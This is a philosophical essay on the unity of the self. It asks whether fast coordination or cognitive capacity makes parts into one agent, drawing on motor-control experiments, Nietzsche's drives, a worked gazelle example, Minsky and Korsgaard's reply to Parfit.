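# What Makes a System One Self: Coordination Speed or Cognitive Capacity

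## What it means for many parts to be one self

A person, an octopus, an ant colony and a company all consist of parts that can pull in different directions, yet people talk about each of them as one thing that pursues goals. The problem of the unity of the self is to say what makes a system of parts one agent rather than several. The problem is philosophical, but most of its hard cases come from biology, neuroscience and engineering. One answer is that parts make up a single self when they coordinate fast enough to keep pursuing the same goals. Another is that a system is a single self because it can, as a whole, reason, reflect or form a model of itself.

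When someone lifting a full cup is bumped on the arm, the shoulder has to resist the push, and the fingers have to tighten by an amount that depends on what the shoulder is about to do. Crevecoeur, Thonnard and colleagues (2016), in *Long-Latency Feedback Coordinates Upper-Limb and Hand Muscles during Object Manipulation Tasks*, timed a laboratory version of this. They put the right arms of sixteen people in a robotic exoskeleton, had them pinch a 330-gram object between thumb and index finger, and pushed the shoulder without warning. Pushes that sent the hand away from the target it had to reach called for a stronger correction and a firmer grip than pushes towards it. In both the shoulder and the hand, muscle activity began to reflect the target's position after about 60 milliseconds, a figure pooled from all sixteen people because individual recordings were too noisy. If the nervous system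 had issued the arm's correction and only then predicted the grip it required, the hand should have lagged by roughly 20 milliseconds, 10 for processing and 10 for the longer route to the fingers. The two responses occurred together instead, so Crevecoeur and colleagues infer that the feedback response coordinates both sets of muscles directly.

Suppose six able engineers run a reservoir as a committee, and a storm fills it overnight. One member orders the gates opened to spare the dam. Another orders them shut to protect the town downstream. A third sends the gate crew home because the road is flooding. Each has a sensible plan, but they cannot confer until morning.

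Each of the six committee members has more cognitive capacity than a forearm. Even so, it is natural to say that one person steadied the cup, while several people did different things to the reservoir. The contrast doesn't show whether coordination speed or cognitive capacity explains the difference, because that night the members could not agree in time and the committee also had no reasoning of its own, separate from that of its members.

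### Kind, number and boundary

"Is it one self?" runs three questions together:

1. *Kind*: is this thing a self at all?
2. *Number*: how many selves are present?
3. *Boundary*: where does a given self end and the rest of the world begin?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson distinguishes similar questions about persons. One is what a person is, which is answered by completing the formula "Necessarily, x is a person at time t if and only if". Another is what determines how many persons there are, such as which facts make eight billion the right number for the earth's population. Answering both still leaves open whether a person extends exactly as far as the skin. Olson thinks these questions are largely independent and complains that many discussions leave it unclear which one is at stake.

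The reservoir committee shows that these questions are distinct. One person might doubt that any committee could be an agent, which is a doubt about kind. Another might accept that committees can be agents but ask whether the story contains a seventh agent besides the six engineers. If it does, the engineers are still agents, since an agent can have agents as parts. A third person might be sure there is a seventh agent but unsure whether it includes the gate crew.

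The count also depends on whether one is counting minds or persons. In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Elizabeth Schechter concludes that after surgeons disconnect a patient's cerebral hemispheres, the patient has two minds but is only one person. Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing her book, wants more attention given to the possibility that such a patient has no definite number of minds.

Olson avoids the word "self" because people often use it without any clear meaning, but it is usable once defined. Here, an *agent* is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and a *self* is an agent counted as one, to which actions and goals belong as its own. This definition of an agent is deliberately broad. Elisabeth Pacherie observes in *Agency* (2026) that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. John Locke required much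 more of a *person*, who must be "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection". Starting from his definition would exclude the ant colony without examining it. The broader definition leaves open what it takes for an agent to count as one, and a follower of Locke can still argue that it takes reflection.

Even accounts that set a low bar for agency tend to require some kind of unity. According to a review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha requires "unity of purpose" before treating something as a biological agent. For him, that purpose is enhancing fitness, and organisms are the main examples of agents because they have this unity more readily than genes or groups do.

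### Acting as one and experiencing as one

*Unity of agency* is the condition in which a system's parts act as one agent. *Unity of consciousness* is the condition in which one subject has several experiences together. Masrour, Brook and Raymont, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025), illustrate unity of consciousness with a driver at a red light who sees protesters crossing while she hears a song on the radio. There is something it is like for her to see them, to hear the song, and to do both at once. They call this last feature phenomenal unity, one of ten notions of unified consciousness they list. Another, access unity, is closer to agency because it means the driver can use what she sees and hears in the same piece of reasoning, or report both. They point out that access unity would apply equally to a "zombie", an imaginary duplicate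 of the driver that has no experiences.

Real cases also suggest that the two unities differ. *Spatial Accuracy of Predictive Saccades Determines the Performance of Continuous Visuomotor Action* describes an experiment in which Prablanc and Martin moved the target of a reach during a rapid eye movement, when the brain suppresses vision. People did not notice the jump, but their hands still went to the new position. This shows that eye and arm can coordinate around a change that the person never experiences as a change. It is not an example of agency without consciousness, because the participants were awake and meant to reach.

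Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase may act as one for as long as the job lasts, though nobody feels both pairs of aching arms. Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), allows that people who can communicate may, for a given activity, "become a single agent".

Korsgaard still treats the unity of consciousness as one instance of the unity of agency, because it consists in the ability to coordinate conscious activities such as looking, thinking and moving. We need unity of agency, on her view, because we have to act with a single body. Daniel Dennett also ties experience to function. Brook and Raymont, in an earlier version of their encyclopedia entry, quote his view that it is like nothing to be an ant colony or a brace of oxen, since neither has the functional unity "to distinguish an I from a we". Both positions are substantive claims about how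 agency and experience relate, and stating or disputing them requires separate terms for the two unities.

Either kind of unity can hold at a moment or over time. A person's parts may work together during one reach, yet she may abandon on Tuesday everything she planned on Monday. Korsgaard notes that this can happen even though her body persists, because the same body could house a series of agents, each unified while it lasts. Actions take time. Reaches in a typical laboratory task last more than half a second, and a correction needs time to begin. Unity at a moment therefore means unity across something like a single action or decision, since for action it cannot mean unity at an instant. Unity over time means unity across many actions or decisions.

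### Parts, motives and links

A *part* is any component of a system that can influence what the system does, whether or not the component is itself an agent. For example, the spinal circuit that tenses a muscle when something stretches it is a part of a person. This circuit also shows that a part may share little in the aims of the whole. Codol, Kashefi and colleagues (2023), in *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward*, offered people money for fast movements and measured seven kinds of corrective response. The spinal response, which arrives about 25 milliseconds after a push and resists it whatever the task, was the same with or without the money. The response that runs through the cortex, at about 50 milliseconds, grew stronger in three of the five muscles they recorded. So within one arm movement, what the person stands to gain affects only some of the circuits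 involved.

A *drive* is a standing tendency towards a kind of activity or a regulated state that requires no thought about its object. A sleeper who pulls up the blanket as the room cools acts from a drive to stay warm. A *desire* is a motive with a represented object, which can enter into reasoning. Someone who wants a particular cup of coffee because they have a long meeting ahead has a desire, and can give it up when they learn that the coffee is cold.

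Desires can conflict in ways that reasoning has to sort out. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Nicholas Shea discusses what it would take for an AI system to be an agent, and gives the human example of a guest at a buffet who wants both food and status among friends. If the guest trades status for food at one moment and food for status the next, each action undoes the last, however well calculated. Shea concludes that an agent needs mechanisms that keep such trade-offs fairly stable.

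A *control loop* is a cycle in which a system senses a deviation from a target, acts to reduce it and senses again. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic statement of the idea that the "margin of error" between the present state and the goal controls behaviour. When a person carries a glass of water to the mouth, in the paper's example, the person sets the purpose, and control loops determine which muscles contract and in what order. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, until the water spills. The goal is intact and the correcting signals still arrive, but the corrections overshoot.

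Henry Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, goes further and describes organisms as collections of such loops. On this view, a drive could be thought of as a loop with a fixed target. But a loop does not control every purposeful act from start to finish. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake's strike, which is probably over before any signal from the eye could alter it. The snake would then have to coordinate its muscles during the strike without updates on the prey's position.

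One of two measures of the links between parts is *latency*, the time a signal takes to get from one part to another. A command from the brain takes about 10 milliseconds longer to reach the muscles of the hand than those of the upper arm. Movement researchers also use the word for the whole delay between a disturbance and the response, including processing. This delay depends on the sense involved. *Investigating the Speed and Accuracy of Human Movement Corrections* (Abdulrabba, Facchini and Manson, 2025) found that when the target of a reach was shifted by three centimetres, people corrected sooner if the target was a finger of their own other hand than if it was a light.

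*Bandwidth* is the amount of information a link can carry per unit of time. A doorbell has low latency and very low bandwidth, while a lorry full of hard drives has high latency and very high bandwidth. The engineers at the reservoir could perhaps have rung one another's doorbells in time, but that would not have let them compare plans.

### The two criteria stated

These terms turn the answers from the opening into definite claims. Authors seldom contrast those answers directly, so the wording is a reconstruction of two tendencies rather than a quotation of two schools.

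> *Speed criterion*: parts form one self if and only if they coordinate fast enough to keep pursuing shared goals.

> *Capacity criterion*: a system is one self if and only if the system as a whole has certain cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, reflecting on its own motives or modeling itself.

Parts coordinate "fast enough" if they can settle a difference before it spoils the goal. That allows about a tenth of a second for a tilting cup and perhaps a few hours for a filling reservoir. How much delay a given loop can tolerate is a mathematical question. The parts must also have "shared goals". Two fencers respond to each other within a fraction of a second, but nobody takes them for one self. In the capacity criterion, the most important words are "as a whole", because a committee does not reason just because its six members are clever. The list of capacities is loose, so a defender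 has to say which of them count. For example, an animal might reason about where food is without ever reflecting on its motives.

Each criterion makes two claims at once, and it is possible to hold only one of them:

1. *Speed is necessary but may not be sufficient.* Without fast enough coordination there is no single self, but a self may need something more. The committee fails on the night of the storm. A central-heating system, whose thermostat and boiler keep a house warm together, passes this test and may still not be a self.
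2. *Speed is sufficient but may not be necessary.* Any parts that coordinate fast enough on shared goals are one self, including those of the heating system, if keeping a house warm counts as a shared goal. Slower systems might qualify on other grounds.
3. *Capacity is necessary but may not be sufficient.* Nothing that lacks the relevant capacities is a self. A system that has them could still fall short, for instance because it never acts on what it concludes.
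4. *Capacity is sufficient but may not be necessary.* A committee that reasons its way to a common judgment by post over several months is one self, however slow the post. An insect that cannot reflect might be one too.

Several of these are compatible. For example, someone can hold that speed and capacity are both necessary, but sufficient only together. As full criteria, speed and capacity conflict when a system meets one but not the other, so the informative cases are systems that coordinate quickly but don't reflect, and systems that reflect but coordinate slowly.

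Even if no such system existed, and every quickly coordinated system also modelled itself, people could still disagree about which feature *makes* a system one self. Both criteria would be true, but as Masrour, Brook and Raymont point out about theories of unified consciousness, an "if and only if" is symmetric while explanation is not. Such criteria also classify a system as either one self or not, though being one self may come in degrees. Shea treats the sophistication of an agent's coherence mechanisms as a matter of degree. He adds that the threat of incoherence grows as the machinery for choosing and controlling behaviour becomes more complex. If so, extra capacity would increase the need for coordination.

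The two criteria also fit different questions. Coordination speed bears most directly on how many selves there are and where their boundaries lie, because it separates the parts that belong together from those that do not. Cognitive capacity bears most directly on whether something is the kind of thing that can be a self. One account can therefore use both criteria, and two authors who seem to disagree about what makes a self may be answering different questions.

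## Drives and desires as the parts to be coordinated

A creature's motives are the parts of it most likely to push it toward conflicting actions. A shoulder and a hand can move out of sync, but neither has aims that could compete with the other's. A person can be hungry and frightened at the same time, and must use the same body to respond to both. To explain how parts become one self, we have to identify these motives and show how one of them comes to move the body.

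### From Plato's soul to Nietzsche's drives

Plato used inner conflict to argue that the soul has parts. In Book IV of the *Republic*, he says that the same thing cannot do opposite things in the same respect at the same time. But a thirsty man may refuse to drink. Part of him wants the water and another part holds him back, so Plato concludes that appetite and reason are distinct. He adds a third part, spirit, the source of anger and pride. His example is Leontius, who longs to stare at corpses and curses his eyes when he gives in. A just person puts reason in charge of the other two parts and so becomes one instead of many. Because reason unifies the soul, Plato's view can be reconstructed as closer to the capacity criterion, although he also expects the other parts to accept reason's rule.

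Friedrich Nietzsche kept the comparison between soul and state, as Miyasaki points out in *Nietzsche's unwitting case for equality*, but he gave no part a natural right to rule. In section 12 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he attacks "soul-atomism", the belief that the soul is eternal and indivisible. He keeps the word "soul" but suggests other meanings for it, including a "society constructed out of drives and affects" (the translation used in Riccardi's *Virtuous Homunculi*). Affects are felt states such as fear or shame.

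Section 19 applies the idea to willing. Someone who forces himself out of a warm bed feels that he has given an order, but he also has to obey it, and he feels the reluctance too. Nietzsche thinks the word "I" hides this dual role. The person identifies with the side that commands and takes credit for the whole result, much as the governing class of a well-run state identifies with the state's successes. Nietzsche adds that the body is itself a society of many souls.

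It is hard to say what holds such a society together. In an unpublished note that Riccardi quotes, Nietzsche describes the human body as an alliance of living beings that depends on "lightning-fast communication" among them. This is the nearest he comes to the speed criterion, but he says only that the alliance needs fast communication to work, not that this makes it one self. Riccardi thinks Nietzsche soon dropped the picture, since he gives each of these tiny beings a will and an intellect in the note but builds the self from drives in his published books.

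Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick interpret the published view politically, so that one drive outranks another because the lower drive recognises the higher drive's right to win. Riccardi objects that recognising a right is something whole persons do. He prefers Ken Gemes's suggestion that the higher drive is the one that takes control of the creature's resources, which doesn't require either drive to be aware of the other. Gemes imagines someone who notices a fairly large animal nearby. The person's eyes search for the quickest way to the animal if the drive for nourishment is stronger, and for the quickest way out if the drive for survival is stronger.

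The homunculus fallacy underlies this dispute. The fallacy is to explain what a person can do by placing a little person inside who can already do it. If the drives that make up a self could reason and negotiate, each drive would itself be a self, and we would have to ask again what makes it one. Riccardi adopts Daniel Dennett's solution, which allows an explanation to use little agents as long as those at each level are stupider than those above, down to units that only add and subtract and that a machine could replace.

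Nietzsche probably did not have a theory this orderly. Tom Stern, in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives* (2015), denies that Nietzsche had any coherent account of drives that could explain the self. The modern readings are still worth considering because we can judge them as accounts of motivation, whether or not they match Nietzsche's own view.

### How drives differ from desires

Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, gives the most useful of these readings for telling drives from desires. Some desires begin with something a person perceives, as when someone walks past an ice cream shop on a hot day and wants an ice cream. A drive starts from inside and keeps coming back. Hunger, for example, can arise with no food in sight, and it returns a few hours after a meal.

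Katsafanas also borrows Sigmund Freud's distinction between a drive's *aim* and its *object*. The aim is the drive's characteristic activity, such as eating or fighting, and it stays the same. The object is whatever that activity is directed at on a given occasion, and almost anything suitable will do. An aggressive man shouts at a driver who pulls in front of him, and on a day without traffic he is rude to a distracted cashier. He had no prior quarrel with either. A desire for revenge on a particular driver differs from such a drive because rudeness to a cashier could not satisfy it.

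In both cases the man believes that he has been provoked. On Katsafanas's reading, drives typically work by changing what stands out to a person and how it looks, so that the cashier's distraction appears as a snub and a sharp remark seems called for. They seldom push a person blindly into action. Katsafanas describes drives as dispositions that generate such affective orientations, and he also uses this point to answer the homunculus worry. When a drive is active, the whole organism, not the drive itself, sees the world in a way that amounts to an evaluation.

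That effect on attention doesn't by itself distinguish drives from desires, since a person who wants coffee will also notice cafés. A better test is what happens when the object is no longer available. If the café is shut, the desire for a cup from that café can't be satisfied, but a drive with the same source will shift to another object, such as a vending machine.

A creature can also act on a drive without any idea of what the behaviour is for. Katsafanas cites a nineteenth-century description of a solitary wasp that stocks her nest with grubs to feed larvae she never sees, because she leaves before her eggs hatch. Writers of the period disagreed about how aware such an animal is. Some compared it to a clockwork mechanism or a sleepwalker, while others allowed that the wasp might know she was collecting grubs but not why. Arthur Schopenhauer extended the second view to human love. In his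 account, the lover thinks only of one irresistible person, but the reproductive drive has produced that thought.

If Schopenhauer and Katsafanas are right, drives and desires are on different levels, and one drive can give rise to many desires in succession. Reasons can remove a desire in a way that they cannot remove a drive. A thirsty hiker who learns that the stream is polluted may stop wanting to drink from it, but she will still be thirsty. Reasoning can therefore settle some conflicts between desires by showing that one rests on a mistake, but coordinating two active drives usually means dividing limited time and bodily resources between them.

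Nietzsche drew a more drastic conclusion. In *Daybreak* he writes that when a person fights one drive, the intellect is only the "blind instrument" of a rival drive. Riccardi, interviewed in Marshall's *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, applies the same thought to the self, saying that the reflective point of view is just that of whichever drives are dominant. Reflection could not then unite the drives from a position above them, which would be a problem for the capacity criterion. But even if some drive prompts every act of reflection, reflection may still change which drive wins. The hiker's thirst may prompt her to think about the stream, and thinking may lead her to walk on.

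### Control loops that share one body

A control loop is about as unintelligent as an agent can be, since it responds only to error, the deviation from its target. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, an openly speculative series of blog essays, builds a theory of motivation from such loops, which it calls governors. In this theory, a person has governors for thirst, pain, fear and much else, and each can control the same legs and mouth.

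The body therefore needs a selection step. In the proposed model, each governor "votes" for actions that would reduce its error. Votes are a metaphor for signal strength, and a larger error produces more of them. Eating a hamburger gets votes from several governors because it supplies salt, fat and calories. The essay adds a gate that ignores very small errors, so that slight hunger doesn't send a person out for food.

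Vertebrate brains seem to have a mechanism for choosing between competing actions. Slime Mold Time Mold quotes Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a jawless fish, in which regions of the brain send competing bids to the striatum, part of a group of structures called the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia block all the competing movements by default and release the one whose bid succeeds. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares brains with software agents, also gives loops through the basal ganglia a role in choosing between actions. It places them above faster circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem that stabilise posture and breathing. A spinal circuit can work without information about where the animal is going, so only some of the animal's loops have to compete for control of its body.

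The loop model fits hunger and thirst well, because both subside when the creature gets what it lacks. Katsafanas's aggressive man fits less easily. He looks for occasions to be angry, whereas a loop such as a thermostat corrects errors but does not seek them out. Slime Mold Time Mold acknowledges a similar problem with curiosity, which often grows when someone acts on it, and treats curiosity as a special case.

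People avoid a hot stove even when they feel no pain, so Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that governors may vote based on how they predict an action would change their error. A governor that does this needs some representation of stoves and of what they do to hands. Such a representation is part of what distinguishes a desire from a drive, so the difference between the two becomes one of degree.

### Hunger, thirst and fear in one gazelle

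An invented example shows what the selection step has to get right. A gazelle is standing at a patch of grass, five minutes' walk from a water hole. Its hunger and thirst each have an error signal. Hunger rises by 1 point a minute when the gazelle isn't eating and falls by 4 points a minute when it is. Thirst rises and falls at the same rates, depending on whether the gazelle is drinking. Hunger starts at 20, thirst at 18 and fear at 0.

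Suppose first that the gazelle always acts on its largest error. It eats for one minute, which brings hunger down to 16 while thirst climbs to 19. Thirst is now larger, so the gazelle sets off for the water. Both errors grow equally on the way, so it doesn't turn back. It arrives with hunger at 21 and thirst at 24 and drinks for one minute. That leaves hunger at 22 and thirst at 20, so it walks back to the grass.

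In the next case, the only change is that the gazelle stays with its current task unless a rival error exceeds that task's error by more than 10 points. The table tracks both animals.

| Minute | Largest error wins | Hunger, thirst | With persistence | Hunger, thirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts eating | 20, 18 | starts eating | 20, 18 |
| 1 | leaves the grass | 16, 19 | still eating | 16, 19 |
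| 3 | walking to water | 18, 21 | leaves the grass | 8, 21 |
| 8 | walking to grass | 23, 21 | reaches the water | 13, 26 |
| 13 | leaves the grass again | 23, 26 | leaves the water | 18, 6 |
| 18 | reaches the water | 28, 31 | reaches the grass | 23, 11 |
| 24 | reaches the grass | 34, 32 | walking to water | 4, 17 |

In 24 minutes, the first gazelle has spent 20 walking and only 4 eating or drinking. Each of its choices was reasonable given the two errors at that moment, but both needs have grown. If it carries on, it will die of hunger or thirst within reach of food and water. The second gazelle has spent 13 minutes eating or drinking, and its needs are under control.

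We can also calculate how long the gazelle must persist at each place to keep up with its needs. Let *w* be the number of minutes it walks in each direction and *k* the number of minutes it spends at each place. Over one round trip, hunger rises by 1 point a minute while the gazelle walks and drinks, and falls by 4 points a minute while it eats. The total change is 2*w* + *k* − 4*k*, or 2*w* − 3*k*, and thirst changes by the same amount. The gazelle keeps up only if *k* is at least two-thirds of *w*. With a five-minute walk, it must stay at each place for at least three minutes and twenty seconds. If the grass grew at the water's edge, *w* would be close to zero and the gazelle would lose almost no time by switching constantly.

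Persistence should give way to a much stronger drive, such as fear. At minute 10 the second gazelle is drinking, with hunger at 15 and thirst at 18, when a lion appears and fear jumps to 60. Fear exceeds thirst by far more than 10 points, so the gazelle runs. A rule of always finishing the current task would also have prevented the pointless walking, but it would have kept the gazelle at the water for another four and a half minutes.

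The same margin then stops the gazelle from returning too soon. Suppose fear falls by 10 points a minute once the gazelle is running, while thirst keeps rising. At minute 14, thirst has reached 22 and fear is down to 20. The gazelle would turn back then without the margin, but instead it keeps its distance until minute 15, when fear is at 10 and thirst at 23.

Household thermostats use the same device, which engineers call hysteresis. A boiler that comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21 does not keep switching on and off. Slime Mold Time Mold's selector also has a margin, but there an action must beat the runner-up by some number of votes before it happens at all. If running for the bus gets 152 votes and drinking coffee gets 151, the person does neither and misses the bus. A margin that protects only the task already under way avoids this deadlock.

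The gazelle that starves reacts sooner to changes in its own needs than the one that survives. So the speed criterion is plausible only if "fast enough" doesn't require a creature to reconsider what to do at every change in its motives. Speed matters because some signals, such as those of a lion, must reach the selection step in time to interrupt what the creature is doing. Persistence requires no reflection, since adding a fixed number to one side of a comparison can keep a creature on the same course of action long enough to eat.

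### Minsky on the single self

The model leaves no obvious place for someone who does the selecting, though many people feel there has to be someone. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that if a community of computers lives in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and it had better be him.

In *One Self or Many?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, mocks the idea of a puppeteer inside the head who does a person's wanting and choosing. He asks what use a mind would be if such a self existed. Minsky suggests that people imagine an inner self precisely because there is no one inside to make them do what they want. But he does not dismiss the concept as worthless. People sometimes think of themselves as a single thing and sometimes as a set of parts with different tendencies, and neither view ever satisfies them completely.

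In *The Self*, a draft chapter for a later book, Minsky (2005) argues that the single-self view saves effort, since nobody could get through a day while trying to understand everything in their own mind. But its explanations are only labels, such as the claim that you see because your self looks out through your eyes. Minsky compares self-knowledge to finding out why a car won't start, which takes a mechanical model of the car if the key is stuck and an electrical one if there is no spark. A person likewise needs several models of herself, and may think of herself as a business partner in one situation and a member of a family in another. When someone asks whether she is still the same person, Minsky would ask which of these models best serves the present purpose.

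Even if the single self is only a convenient model, how well it predicts behavior depends on how the system works. We can predict where the persistent gazelle will be in five minutes by treating it as one agent that is "going for water", but treating the reservoir committee as one agent on the night of the storm would predict almost nothing. The simplification works for the gazelle because its drives reach a common selection step and the chosen action then lasts.

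Minsky also observes that people may feel most unified just when others find them most confused, so a feeling of unity is weak evidence that someone's motives are coordinated.

### Shared drives and conflicting drives

Sharing drives does not make parts into one self. Two hungry gazelles have the same type of drive, but each has its own loop, and grass that one eats does nothing for the other's hunger. Katsafanas's distinction between a drive's aim and its object makes the example stronger. The gazelles' drives have the same aim, eating, and when they also fix on the same object, such as the last green tuft in the field, the animals are most likely to fight.

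A gazelle's hunger and thirst differ in both aim and object, yet they belong to one agent. The same animal must meet both needs, and a single selection step determines which way it moves. The "shared goals" in the speed criterion must mean a common outcome that all the parts help to bring about, such as keeping this one animal alive, because if the phrase meant goals of the same type, a herd would count as one self as soon as its members moved together quickly.

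Conflict between drives does not destroy unity. Katsafanas discusses an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A mother thinks that her son has married beneath him and finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and tiresomely juvenile. But she also wants to be fair, and she suspects that she is jealous. She makes herself look again, and over time the younger woman comes to seem spontaneous and youthful, though her behaviour has not changed. The mother's two motives were in conflict throughout, but it would be strange to say that she was two people until one of them won.

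Ambivalence even seems to require a single agent. If the jealousy belonged to the mother and the wish to be fair belonged to her sister, they might quarrel, but neither would be torn. The mother is torn because both motives bear on how she herself sees and will treat her daughter-in-law. Korsgaard builds on this need to choose among one's desires. A person may also wish to be rid of one of the motives, or have to compromise between what they want tonight and what they will want tomorrow.

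A defender of unity through harmony could reply that ambivalence is still a defect, and that enough of it would leave no agent at all. The starving gazelle lends this reply some support, but its motives conflict no more than those of its healthier twin. Both animals start with the same two errors and differ in how they resolve the conflict.

*The Mind as an Operating System*, a poster abstract for a 2026 conference, turns this idea into a general account of agency, proposing that coherent agency requires governance rather than psychological unity. An operating system schedules a computer's programs, controls what each can access and settles their conflicts, but it does not do their work. Similarly, on this account, the self regulates how a person's motives compete and cooperate but does not originate them. The sense of being one "I" results from regulating them successfully.

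The contrast with unity is partly verbal. The abstract uses "unity" to mean a single subject or executive centre that does all the deciding, but governance is still supposed to produce unity of agency. On this reading, the proposal explains unity of agency without an inner ruler and without requiring motives to agree. It sets no minimum speed for governance and does not require the governing process to be reflective, so the gazelle's ten-point margin would count as a very small conflict-resolution policy.

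Its most distinctive claim is that the worst failure of agency is capture rather than fragmentation. In capture, a configuration that a person absorbed from parents or culture, or built up as a defence, takes over the executive position and shuts out what the abstract calls the affective core. The result can be perfectly coherent, as in the abstract's example of a high-functioning individual who systematically harms others, describes their own life as irreproachable and feels no distress. As Riccardi explains it, Nietzsche describes the fanatic similarly, as someone whose whole mind serves the ends of one drive.

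A captured person still acts as one agent, perhaps more consistently than most people do. The complaint that this agency is no longer the person's own is therefore about ownership rather than unity. To address it, the proposal has to explain why the affective core belongs to the person in a way that the absorbed configuration does not, since upbringing shapes feelings too. The proposal makes testable predictions, for example that patients with the same diagnosis will show different neural and behavioural patterns if different regimes govern them. Confirming this would support the classification of regimes but would not establish which of a person's motives are really theirs.

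## The argument that one body requires one agent

When the gazelle is both hungry and thirsty, it has only one set of legs to act on both needs, and its survival depends on how it resolves the conflict. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard starts from a similar fact about human beings, arguing that a person has to count as one agent because they must act and have only one body to act with.

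The article is a reply to Derek Parfit, who defends a reductionist view of persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On this view, a person's existence consists only in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. What matters in survival is having enough psychological links to a later person, such as memories and intentions that the later person carries out, and these links can become fewer over a lifetime. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, gives the example of saving for retirement. Suppose someone saves because she will be the pensioner who spends the money. She seems to lose that reason if she learns that hardly any links will connect her to the pensioner. Parfit concludes only that she may rationally care less about the pensioner, and leaves her free to go on saving.

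### Two grounds for being one agent

Korsgaard grants, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes a person identical to whoever will occupy her body later. She thinks the person still has practical reasons to regard the two as one agent. To find those reasons, she first considers the person at a single moment. Someone reading an article may also be tapping a foot and feeling thirsty, and she has ambitions and vices that barely affect what she is experiencing just then. Korsgaard asks what makes all of these belong to one person if no inner ego owns them.

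Korsgaard gives two grounds. She writes in continuous prose, so the numbered steps here are a reconstruction. The first ground goes like this:

1. At any moment, a person has motives that can conflict.
2. She has only one body with which to act.
3. If each side of a conflict sends its own orders to the limbs, the orders contradict each other and neither side gets what it is after.
4. She has to act.
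5. So her parts must somehow settle on one course of action, and to that extent she must be one agent.

Korsgaard illustrates the third step by imagining that the two halves of someone's brain disagree and each tries to move the body its own way. Neither succeeds until they agree. She also cites Aristotle, who held that a single thing in the soul must originate movement, however many appetites a person has, because people do act.

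The second ground concerns how a choice looks to the person making it:

1. When she deliberates, she does not wait to see which desire wins. She takes herself to be choosing between them.
2. Choosing requires reasons for or against acting on a desire. The strength of the desire may be one of those reasons, but counting it as a reason differs from letting the desire prevail.
3. Her reasons depend on some principle or way of choosing that she regards as expressing herself.
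4. So in deliberating she identifies with that principle, and thinks of herself as one thing that stands over all her desires.

Neither ground relies on a separate entity that chooses. Korsgaard says only that it is "as if" there were something over and above the desires, and she allows that the strongest desire may in fact win.

### Animals that coordinate without deliberating

The first ground, coordination, would apply to any creature with several motives and one body, whether or not it ever thought about its motives. The second depends on a cognitive capacity, the ability to stand back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Korsgaard treats the two as elements of a single practical unity, but her account contains a version of both the speed criterion and the capacity criterion, and the two elements do not always occur together.

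A cat stalking a bird has to keep low, place her feet quietly and hold back her pounce while watching the bird. She coordinates all this without asking whether she has good reason to hunt. In the 1989 article, Korsgaard describes such an animal as knowing exactly what she is doing, in a practical sense, although she may not know anything *about* it. Her attention is on the smell of the prey and the grass under her feet.

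Korsgaard gives a fuller account of such animals in *Self-Constitution* (2009). Kohler (2021) explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals* that Korsgaard analyses every action into an incentive and a principle. An incentive is a representation that already inclines the creature to act, as when a hawk sees a mouse as something to chase. Human beings can choose their principles, while in other animals instinct fills this role by connecting what the animal perceives with a way of responding. If the sight of the mouse simply set off the chase, the hawk would be controlled by its perceptions. Because the instinct belongs to the hawk's own nature, Korsgaard can say that the whole hawk acts.

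So for Korsgaard, an animal that coordinates its movements without deliberating is still one agent, as long as a representation of the world guides those movements. This condition rules out plants and thermostats. Kohler finds it hard to tell which animals meet it, because Korsgaard says little about perception. He prefers the philosopher Tyler Burge's broader notion of "primitive agency", which covers some creatures that move but can't properly be said to perceive anything.

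Deliberation adds a different way of being governed. A frightened animal can choose between hiding places, but on Korsgaard's account it cannot decide, as a person can, that fear is no reason to hide. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) calls the underlying capacity normative self-government, which means being moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. She believes that non-rational animals lack this capacity.

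The capacity to reflect also creates a problem that the cat never has. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, says Korsgaard thinks that reflection divides the parts of the soul, which a person then has to reunite. Once someone can ask whether to run from what frightens her, something other than instinct must settle the matter. Reflection would then be necessary for a human being to be unified, but not for every agent.

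The opposite separation is harder to find in nature but easy to imagine. Suppose two reasoners share one body, and one has decided on principle to spend the summer in Paris, the other in Rome. Each steps back from its own desires and regards its principle as expressing who it is, so each fully meets the second ground. That ground gives no reason to count them as one agent instead of two. Their reason to become one comes from the first ground, since their body cannot be in both cities. In Korsgaard's argument, then, the shared body mainly determines how many agents there are, though deliberation can explain what sort of agent someone is.

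### Agents of different sizes

Parfit compares a person to a nation, which exists only in the sense that its citizens live together in certain ways on its territory. Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison. In her usage, a nation is a historical or ethnic group whose members share traditions, whereas a state exists only where citizens have adopted a way of resolving conflicts, making decisions and planning together. The citizens only have to treat certain people's decisions as the decisions of them all, which does not require a further entity behind them.

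In Garnett's example, a Canadian pundit who demands that Iran give up its nuclear programme has voiced a private citizen's opinion. If Canada's foreign minister says the same words, Canada has made a demand, because its constitution gives that office the authority to speak for the country.

Authority of this kind can make up for a lack of speed or cognitive capacity, but it is distinct from both. The six engineers at the reservoir could not confer on the night of the storm. They would not have needed to if they had agreed beforehand that the engineer on duty decides in a flood. That engineer's order to the gate crew would have counted as the committee's, and the other five would only have had to keep quiet. A rule like this reduces the information that parts must exchange before they can act as one.

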